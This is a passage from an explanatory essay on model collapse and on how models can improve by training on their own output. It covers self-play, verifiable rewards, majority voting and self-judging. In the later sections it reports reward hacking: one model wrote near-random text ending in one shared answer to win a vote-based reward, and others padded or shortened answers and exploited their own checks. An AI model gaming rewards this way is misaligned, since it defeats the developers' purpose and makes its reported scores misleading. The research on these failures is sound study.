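The outside share can even shrink towards zero, as long as the shares across all generations add up to infinity. Zenil and colleagues compare two schedules. Under 1/(t+2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Under 1/(t+2)², they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum stays below 0.65.

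| Generations | Latest share, first schedule | Gap left | Latest share, second schedule | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.83% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 50.5% |

Under the second schedule, half of the original gap never closes, because the corrections shrink too quickly. The model would write "hoopoe" about 0.5 per cent of the time for ever.

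This helps in thinking about the growth of AI text on the web. If people keep writing at a steady rate and new machine text grows by the same number of pages each generation, the human share falls roughly as in the first schedule, and the model still approaches the human distribution. If machine text roughly doubles each generation, so that the human share goes from a half to a quarter to an eighth, about 29 per cent of the gap never closes. However, human writing still makes up most of the web, and developers can train on a different mix of human and machine text.

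The mixture formula leaves out sampling error, so Zenil and colleagues add a second condition, that the number of outside samples per generation also grows without limit. This number is N × α, where N is the total number of samples in a generation. With the first schedule, it would be enough to draw (t+2)² samples, t+2 of them from outside. Together, the two conditions guarantee that the model converges on the truth, though they are not strictly necessary.

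### One real data point

In 2026 several news reports suggested that much less human data might be enough. Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026), published in Tom's Guide in June, said that even tiny amounts of real human data may prevent the decline. A French report, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), put the amount at a single authentic human example among a vast quantity of artificial data. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) stated that one data point from outside could prevent collapse "in all cases".

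The French report and the press release describe a paper in *Physical Review Letters*, an earlier version of which is *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). *Lost in Retraining* studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes coins, dice and bell curves. In each round, the program fits a model to M data points generated by the previous model and m points from outside. Standard fitting always ends in collapse when there are no outside points, but with one in every round, the model can settle into a stable range of variation whose width does not depend on M. The single example therefore means one per round for as long as the loop continues, and adding one human sentence once would not prevent collapse.

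This guarantees little. Suppose the program estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from one real toss and a very large number of artificial tosses in each round. The paper's formula implies that the estimate eventually wanders over the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. It has not collapsed, because it never gets stuck on "always heads", but someone who checked it in a random round would learn nothing about the coin.

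The same can be done for the die from the earlier example, with diversity measured as the chance that two rolls differ. When M is large, a loop with m real rolls per round keeps on average 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real roll keeps 67 per cent, and ten keep 95 per cent. These figures are averages over a very long time, and the die may still be badly loaded in any given round.

The number of artificial points, M, does affect the speed. The estimate takes on the order of M generations to drift far, so with billions of points, neither the collapse nor the effect of human data in preventing it would be visible within the number of generations a company might train.

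"In all cases" also overstates the paper's claim. Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. They also found that penalising extreme settings of the model may prevent collapse without outside data. For the coin, such a penalty could hold the estimate near 50 per cent even if the real coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time. Preventing collapse in this sense means keeping some variety in the output, which is much easier than keeping the output accurate.

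The researchers warn that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from the simple models they studied. According to King's College London, they saw a similar effect in one other class of simple models and hope to test larger models next.

### Training that ignores what the model already knows

All these remedies are easier to apply if developers can tell real data from synthetic data, but detectors cannot do this reliably. Some researchers are therefore looking for methods that work on unlabelled mixtures of the two.

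In September 2026, the news article *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose method let models tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times higher before they collapsed. The method and figure match those in *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

They reason that a model's own text is unusually easy for it to predict. In ordinary training every token contributes to the loss, but their method leaves out any token to which the model already gave a probability above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. The model therefore learns mostly from text that it predicts less confidently, and a larger share of that text should be human-written.

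They tested this on two language models with about a billion weights each. In every round, the latest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and they added a fixed amount of new human text. By the sixth round, about a sixth of the data was human. This is a harsher test than accumulation because no human passage stays in its original form for more than one round.

The 2.3 figure comes from a test of factual memory in which the model chooses between a true and a false continuation. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the researchers counted anything below 75 per cent as failure. On facts from the oldest data, which the models had rewritten in every round, ordinary training failed between the first and second rounds and the new method failed after three. The new method therefore lasted 2.3 times as long before failing. This doesn't mean that a developer could safely use 2.3 times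 as large a share of synthetic data, although the paper's summary also describes the figure that way. The paper's conclusion gives the gain as 1.7 times.

The broader test scores are less impressive. For one of the models, trained on Wikipedia text, the average over three tests fell from 65.9 to 59.4 per cent with ordinary training, and from 67.8 to 61.1 per cent with the new method. The new method's lead was slightly smaller at the end than at the start, when all the data was human. These scores suggest that it is a generally better way to train that model, but give little sign that it protects against synthetic text in particular. The better evidence is that the models' word frequencies drifted away from those of the original text more slowly with the new method.

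Ignoring too many easy tokens also causes problems. When Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues applied the idea to a bell curve, a threshold that was slightly too low made the curve's spread grow out of control instead of shrinking.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examined the focal loss, a similar method that reduces the weight of confident predictions without ignoring them entirely. A model trained on its own output with this method became underconfident, and changing a single temperature setting largely corrected this. This suggests that some remedies of this kind may mainly change how sure a model is of its answers, and could make its output more varied without restoring any facts it had lost. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that filtering synthetic data by the model's own confidence prevents collapse, but preventing collapse does not necessarily preserve facts.

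### Models that learn from one another

Nearly all of this research studies a single model trained on its own output. The web contains text from many models, made by companies that train on different data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that their experiment leaves this out.

In the die example, suppose two programs each roll their own die 100 times, and both then make a new die from all 200 results. Their new dice are identical, so from then on the pair behaves like one program that rolls 200 times. Diversity is expected to halve in about 139 rounds instead of 69. Adding more models slows the loss from sampling, but a loop that contains only models is still closed.

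Differences between the models help more at the beginning. If one has lost "hoopoe" and another has lost "crow", each can learn the missing word from the other's text, which works like outside data. But training on pooled text also makes the models more alike, so this benefit soon disappears. Pooling can't restore a word that every model has lost, and it doesn't help with an error they all share, such as a preference for likely words.

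The real variety among chatbots is therefore less useful if they have lost the same things. They probably have to a large extent, because their developers draw on much of the same web. That is a reason to treat text from another company's chatbot as a poor substitute for human text, though it still has some value.

### What old data cannot do

Premise 3 is false for any developer who keeps the original data and keeps training on it. The original text restores what synthetic copies have lost. Even as its share of the training data shrinks, it can stop errors from building up, or at least greatly slow the buildup. The strong version of the argument, that decline is inevitable whenever models learn from models, is therefore also false.

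An archive only records what people had written by a certain date. Training on a collection that ends in 2022 can keep a model from losing the word "hoopoe" indefinitely, but the model needs new observations, from people or instruments, to determine whether hoopoes came back to a particular garden in 2026.

The mixture model has a similar limit. Over the generations, human data pulls Q toward P, the human distribution, and Q stays there once it arrives. Nothing in this model would make an AI system better than the people it learned from. That would require something in the training loop that can tell good output from bad.

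## How a model can improve on data it made itself

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. A successor that learns to imitate all 1,000 answers should also be right about 20 per cent of the time. Now suppose the developers add a checker that passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. It passes 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the remaining answers are right, even though the old model wrote them all.

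The gain comes entirely from the difference between the two pass rates. A checker that passed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would keep 100 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so 20 per cent would still be right. Checking multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the pass rates. In the original example, the ratio is 9, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4. A second round would raise them to 81:4, meaning 95 per cent of the remaining answers would be right.

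That forecast assumes that the successor will answer new questions correctly as often as the kept answers were correct. This may not hold if most kept answers were to easy questions, because the successor then learns little about hard ones. The forecast also assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. If the 80 wrong answers passed because of a flaw the checker can never detect, the successor will learn that flaw, and all its wrong answers will pass in the next round. The second round would then lower the share of right answers slightly, to 67 per cent.

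### How good the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when a checker is good enough in a simple case, where each question has two possible answers and the successor has unlimited data. Let φ be the chance that the checker keeps a right answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The successor becomes perfectly accurate if the old model's error rate is below

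p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if the error rate is above it. The checker in the example has a p* of 0.9, so it could cope with a model that is wrong up to 90 per cent of the time. Without a checker, p* is 0.5.

The formula gives the error rate at which exactly half of the kept answers are right. With unlimited data, the simple classifier in the theorem follows the majority, so it can become much more accurate than the answers it learned from. The team's experiments show that wrong answers do more harm in real training than in the theorem.

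In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard algebra problem with a definite numerical answer. The network learned from 200,000 solved examples and got within 1 per cent of the right answer 20.2 per cent of the time. When it wrote 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60.4 per cent of the problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19.2 per cent. The network therefore produced many right answers that it could not identify.

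The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on up to 10 million of the first network's answers. Without a checker, the new network was worse than the first, even with 50 times as much data as the original. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled, but only to about 40 per cent, even though all the answers used for training were right. A poor checker also helped. The new network overtook the first at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every right answer and 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

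A model that writes better text is not always better at choosing which text to train on. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 summarise news articles and used a newer model, Llama-3, to choose which summaries to keep. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its choices worked about as well as training on a random selection. The best results came from keeping the summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by professionals. Training on the top eighth by this measure produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. But this method needed the human summaries for comparison, so it still relied on human information.

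### Learning chess from the rules

The best-known example of a model improving on data it made itself is self-play, in which a program produces its training data by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which starts from a network with random weights.

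1. The network looks at a position, gives every legal move a probability, and estimates how the game will end. At first its output is worthless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to promising positions, or that it has rarely tried.
3. The program counts how often it tried each move and chooses one at random in proportion to these counts.
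4. When the game ends, the rules determine the score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the final score and its move probabilities come closer to the simulation counts. Later games use the updated network.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the final score, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The first part compares the estimate with the actual result, so the network's estimates can't drift away from what actually wins. The second part is the same kind of loss that language models minimise, so AlphaZero also learns by imitation. But it imitates choices the network made with the help of 800 simulations, and these are usually better than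 its first guess.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then a champion chess program. The finished version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It discovered the twelve most popular human openings without training on any human games. Most of the computing went into generating games, which used 5,000 specialised chips, while training the network used 64 newer ones.

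Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the move probabilities during training, so that the program occasionally tried moves whose probability had fallen close to zero. If such a move turned out well, its probability could rise again. The word "hoopoe" in the garden-bird example could not recover this way, because no result could show that dropping it was a mistake.

### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

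Language has no rule for deciding a winner, but some questions have known answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used such questions to train GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on reasoning it had written itself. The paper's main test used 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where people put their grapes just before checking out.

In "STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning", researchers showed the language model GPT-J ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning only if the answer was right, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on what they had kept, and had the new model answer all the questions again. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

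Accuracy on new questions rose from 36.6 to 68.8 per cent. Some of that gain came from practice with this type of question, since GPT-J reached 60.0 per cent when the researchers trained it on the answers alone. The self-written reasoning therefore added about nine points.

The loop eventually stalled because questions the model never answered correctly added nothing to its training data. For these questions, the researchers gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint and added the reasoning to the training data. This raised the score to 72.5 per cent, almost the same as the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger.

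They also taught the model to add long numbers by writing out each column and the digit to carry. At first it got less than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right, but one round of training with hints raised this to 32 per cent. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 per cent of sums with up to five digits right. When the researchers added longer sums to the training, it also solved many with nine or ten digits, though it had never seen any that long. Chiang had used GPT-3's apparent failure to carry the 1 as evidence that such models had not found the rules of arithmetic, but this smaller model learned to carry largely from its own working.

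STaR checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, a guess is right 20 per cent of the time, so some bad reasoning gets through. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to collect more right answers, more of those answers came with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them were worse. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. A model trained on its own output can therefore still get worse, even with an external check, if the check misses too many errors.

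### Rewards that a program can calculate

STaR discards wrong answers, but a model can also learn from them. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When a fixed rule calculates the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train a large model called R1-Zero. The company started with a model that had received only basic training and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and ran its code on a set of tests. The model received one reward for correctness and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

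Each training step used 32 problems, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. The score that counted was relative to the other answers to the same problem:

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model has no difference to learn from, which is the same limit that made STaR stall.

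R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, in which it produced about 5.3 million answers. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised its accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The researchers did not show the model how to reason during this training, but it began to write much longer solutions, check its steps and try other approaches.

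R1-Zero's writing was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution, because the reward didn't depend on readability or consistent language. DeepSeek corrected this in the released model, R1, with examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek had avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning problems, because models can learn to exploit such scoring models.

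### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero wrote its own solutions, but people had collected the problems and the correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need people to collect either. One model sets problems and solves them, and the system checks its work by running code in the programming language Python.

Every problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. When the model proposes a program, the system runs it twice in Python and accepts it only if it runs without errors, uses no function on a list of risky ones, and gives the same output both times. That output becomes the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one.

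The model also gets a reward for setting useful problems. It attempts each of its own problems several times. If it always or never succeeds, the reward for setting the problem is 0. Otherwise the reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so a problem it solves a quarter of the time gets 0.75. As the model improves, old problems become too easy to bring much reward, so it has to set harder ones.

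The researchers started the loop with a single program that simply returned its input. They then tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The table shows the average of the two scores.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
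| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every problem it generated was about code. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since all four models had already learned from large amounts of human text. The weak result for Llama suggests that the loop depends heavily on what a model has already learned.

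Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered, using another 7-billion-parameter model that scored 46.8 with the full method. Without training in how to set problems, it scored 45.4. The full method also shows the model its earlier problems and requires new ones to differ from them. When the model couldn't see its earlier problems, it scored 43.8. When it practised only predicting outputs, it scored 43.3. Variety in the problems apparently mattered more than training the model to set them.

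Python can confirm that a problem is valid but not that it is worth solving. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that models without guidance often end up writing badly posed problems or repeating the same templates. This repetition resembles the loss of variety in unchecked loops, except that the answers remain correct. The paper's remedy is a growing library of skills that guides which problems the model writes next.

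Mathematicians can use an even stricter checker. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step of a proof, so a wrong proof does not pass just because its conclusion is true. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, studied loops in which one part of the system proposes theorems and another tries to prove them. They model theorems as points in a network, with related ones linked. If the network is well connected, proposing theorems by following links at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also note that in practice such systems tend to propose needlessly complicated, unimportant theorems, so they designed a method that favours variety.

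### Where the new information comes from

None of these loops violates the data-processing inequality, because the checker adds information that the model's text did not contain. In the opening example, each verdict provides about 0.36 bits of information about whether an answer is right. A checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often provides no information about this.

In STaR, the extra information came from an answer key that people had written. In AlphaZero it came from the rules of chess, and in Absolute Zero from the rules of Python. In both, it also came from the computation used to work out what those rules imply, which was the job of most of AlphaZero's 5,064 chips.

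Checking proposals is therefore likely to limit progress more than writing them. Zenil and colleagues point out that models can now propose code, proofs and experiments with very little effort, so the bottleneck becomes deciding which ones are good. They also distinguish a system that works without people from one that is cut off from the world. A machine that runs its own laboratory could need very little human help and still get measurements that show it was wrong.

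But most loops so far rely on checks that a computer can do alone. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed research on self-play in language models and found most of it in fields with automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics, and little in fields such as creative writing. Some researchers are extending self-play to tasks with many steps. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, splits the reward into parts that a program can check.

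### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Some researchers accept these gains but doubt that the models learn anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and used a measure called pass@k, which counts the problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The team included Andrew Zhao, the first author of *Absolute Zero*.

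The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

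| | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on problem A, but the rare solution to problem B has disappeared. If the model makes eight attempts at problem B during training, there is an 85 per cent chance that none is right, so the reward usually does nothing to preserve that solution. This is the same kind of loss as the missing "hoopoe", and it shows that part of premise 2 can still hold when a training loop improves the model on average.

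Yue and colleagues ruled out the simplest objection, that the base models were just guessing. They read the reasoning behind the right answers to 25 very hard problems from one set and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems. They concluded that RLVR helps a model find good solutions more efficiently, but that the base model limits which problems it can solve.

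The conclusion depends on what counts as an ability. The researchers acknowledge that a program typing at random would solve every problem given enough attempts, so they kept the number of attempts realistic. A chess player who picks moves at random also has a tiny chance of playing like a champion, but nobody would say that AlphaZero just made this ability more reliable. For someone who gets one answer and can't check it, a model that goes from 5 to 80 per cent correct has come close to gaining a new ability. Someone with a good checker and plenty of computing power may prefer the base model's wider range.

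Several studies from 2026 also challenge the claim that the base model sets the limit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the total. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Restricting training to the hardest group of problems produced a model that beat the base model on difficult tests, even when both had 256 attempts at each problem. This is good evidence that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. However, 256 failures do not prove that the base model could not solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256.

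Other studies tested whether models learn to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on problems made by joining two others improved models' accuracy on problems that joined three. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that had already seen some two-part problems learned to solve longer ones through reinforcement learning, but a model that knew the separate skills and had never seen them combined did not improve. The paper notes that an earlier study found the opposite, so it is unclear how much a model must know at the start.

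Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers the models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true, since a model can gain some features while others stay the same.

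*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that developers should treat preserving rare solutions, making known ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals, because a single reward for right answers does not distinguish between them. It tested a method that preserves a model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping that ability, though the tests covered only one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

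If RLVR only made existing abilities reliable, it would still refute the claim that models must get worse when they learn from their own output, but the gains would run out once a model could reliably do everything within its range. Yue and colleagues did find one method that clearly widened the range of problems a small model could solve, which was to train it on solutions written by a stronger model. This is also training on machine-written text, but it only passes on what the stronger model can do, so some model has to make the discoveries first. The experiments in this dispute mostly used models with a few billion to 32 billion weights and fairly short training, so they do not show how far larger systems can extend their range.

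## What happens when the model judges its own work

In the loops that improved, an answer key, a Python interpreter or the rules of chess determined which outputs the model learned from. Such checks can be expensive to build, and they don't exist for many tasks. Some developers therefore let the model choose among its own outputs, or have a similar model do it. The loop is still closed, but the next model learns from selected outputs instead of all of them.

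The simplest method is majority voting. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. A related method rewards answers in which the model was confident. In self-review, the model grades its outputs one by one, and developers train it on those with the best grades. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a model that graded its own replies and was then trained to prefer the ones it had graded higher. It got better at both following instructions and grading, though according to the paper, the improvement will probably level off in realistic use.

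### A vote on two questions

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 45 per cent of the time and gives two wrong answers 30 and 25 per cent of the time. On question B, it gives a wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, the most common answer wins the vote on both questions. The table shows what happens if each round of training triples the winner's odds.

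| Round | A: right answer | B: leading wrong answer | B: right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 16% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 7% | 47.3% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 2% | 49.0% |

The model has almost stopped giving the right answer to question B, and more rounds of training will make this worse. The training would still look successful to anyone who checked only the average score, because that rises towards 50 per cent.

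He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that if the same answer keeps winning and each training step makes it more likely, its probability tends to 1 whether or not it is right. They also trained a small model on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model just became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

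### Early gains, then collapse

Majority voting can still work surprisingly well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested it on a mathematics model with seven billion weights, which answered each problem 32 times. On two of the three collections of training problems, training on the majority answer worked about as well as training on the true answers. On all three, the model's score on unseen competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level.

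On the third and hardest collection, the score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers match. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

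He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of reward that a model can calculate for itself. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The exception was training on only 32 or 128 problems, where the model settled on its answers without collapsing. The kind of model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting succeeded only with models specialised in mathematics. Another model improved briefly on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps.

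Shafayat and colleagues could prevent or delay the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems, or by taking the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained. They could also stop training when performance peaked, which they detected with a labelled sample of 1 per cent of the collection, or about 170 problems. That sample is an external check, but it requires very little labelling.

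### Why some wrong votes do little harm

The two-question example treats each question separately, whereas real training adjusts the same weights for every question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own vote caused less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. The other questions in the batch caused the rest. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the training step still made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of them.

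Wrong votes cancel out if their errors are unrelated. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the true right-or-wrong labels at random, the overall direction of training stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a rule that favoured short answers removed most of the useful direction, and reversing 31 per cent by that rule made training push the model slightly in the wrong direction.

Training with true answers still worked better than training with majority voting. Before training, the most common of the model's 64 answers was right on 74.7 per cent of test problems. After 20 steps, that figure rose to 77.2 per cent with majority voting and 84.5 per cent with true answers.

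A 20-step run is also much shorter than the runs that collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied how training on one problem affects the others, and found that these interactions have a protective effect that wears away as the model learns. This may be why majority voting can work for 20 steps and fail after 500.

### When checking is easier than producing

Self-judging can help if a model is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this difference the generation–verification gap and measure it by how much a model's answers improve when it filters them with its own check. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and its check passes 30 of those and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Half of the answers that pass are right, up from 40%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The check adds no outside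 facts, but it can use knowledge that the model had and failed to apply the first time.

How much a model improves by checking its own answers depends on the task. A model with 72 billion weights got 41 per cent of trivia questions right, and checking added less than one percentage point. If a model never learned who won a match, it has nothing to check its answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 9 per cent of the time, and checking added 17 points. Versions with seven billion weights or fewer gained almost nothing on Sudoku, even though checking a finished grid takes only a few simple rules. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that small models often changed right answers into wrong ones when revising.

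As a model trains on the answers it selects, the gap in quality between those answers and its ordinary output shrinks. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, perhaps because they could not recognise right answers that they rarely gave. Once the gap has closed, the model gains nothing further from training on its own selections.

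The gap can last longer when the check is very easy. He and colleagues had models solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, and then check their own solutions. Finding the right combination is hard, but working out whether it gives the target is easy. After about 200 steps, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered and the true score kept rising. A model already tuned to follow instructions rose from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent.

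### Code that the model approves itself

Programming allows a direct comparison between self-review and outside checks. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran a five-round loop with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those.

One outside filter kept programs that compiled (Python accepted them as valid code), and another rejected short or repetitive ones. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept a quarter of them, either those most predictable to it or those it rated most clearly as "good" instead of "bad". The table shows the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a standard test.

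| Model | Start | After 5 rounds, no filter | Best outside filter | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every loop made every model worse. Three of the four models did best with self-review on this test, and two did best with no filter on another. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that stable training needs outside checks.

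The outside filters were weak because a valid program can still do the wrong thing. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of training programs that ran successfully from 33 to 90 per cent, but the model lost most of its ability. In another experiment, a model kept 25 per cent of its starting score with a filter based on running the programs, and 36 per cent without a filter. Adding 5 per cent fresh, verified code to the filtered programs lowered the share kept to 18 per cent. None of these filters tested whether a program solved the problem, whereas the external checks in the successful loops did.

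In the experiment, the model's grades for its own programs rose while the programs got worse, which is a fault specific to self-review. Song, Cai and Zhao also prove that in the extreme case, where a model gives the same grade to everything it is likely to write, selecting by grade has the same effect as not selecting at all.

### Learning to please the judge

Training reinforces whatever raises a judge's score, so a model can learn to raise it in misleading ways without any intention to deceive. Suppose a judge scores an essay as its quality plus a bonus for confident phrasing, and the two vary independently along bell curves. If they vary equally, half of the gain in score from choosing the highest-scoring essays comes from quality. As training continues, the essays may become similar in quality while their phrasing still varies. Once the variance in quality is a tenth of the variance in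 the phrasing bonus, only one eleventh of any further gain in score comes from quality.

A consistent preference like this pushes every essay in the same direction, so the damage doesn't cancel out as random mistakes do. The rewards that He and colleagues tested had such preferences. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. Others averaged the model's uncertainty over all the words, and the model padded its text with repetition because repeated words are easy to predict.

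For open-ended tasks, developers often grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Sometimes a model writes the rubric too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer, so an honest answer had to admit this. In one case, the evidence gave no figure for the chance of preventing an infection. Training with a rubric that awards points for stating a figure would teach a model to invent one.

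### Judges that improve too

If a fixed judge limits progress, one remedy is to train the judge too. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this with a challenger model that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. Training the judge on its own scores could reinforce its mistakes, so the researchers instead used pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. They assumed that the solver's answer would be better than the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks would be better than one written in a single attempt.

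In the main experiment, the challenger and solver had four billion weights each. Scores rose through all ten rounds, while those of two earlier methods peaked after the second round. The average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on questions with definite answers or requirements, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. With a fixed judge, the open-ended score reached only 16.4.

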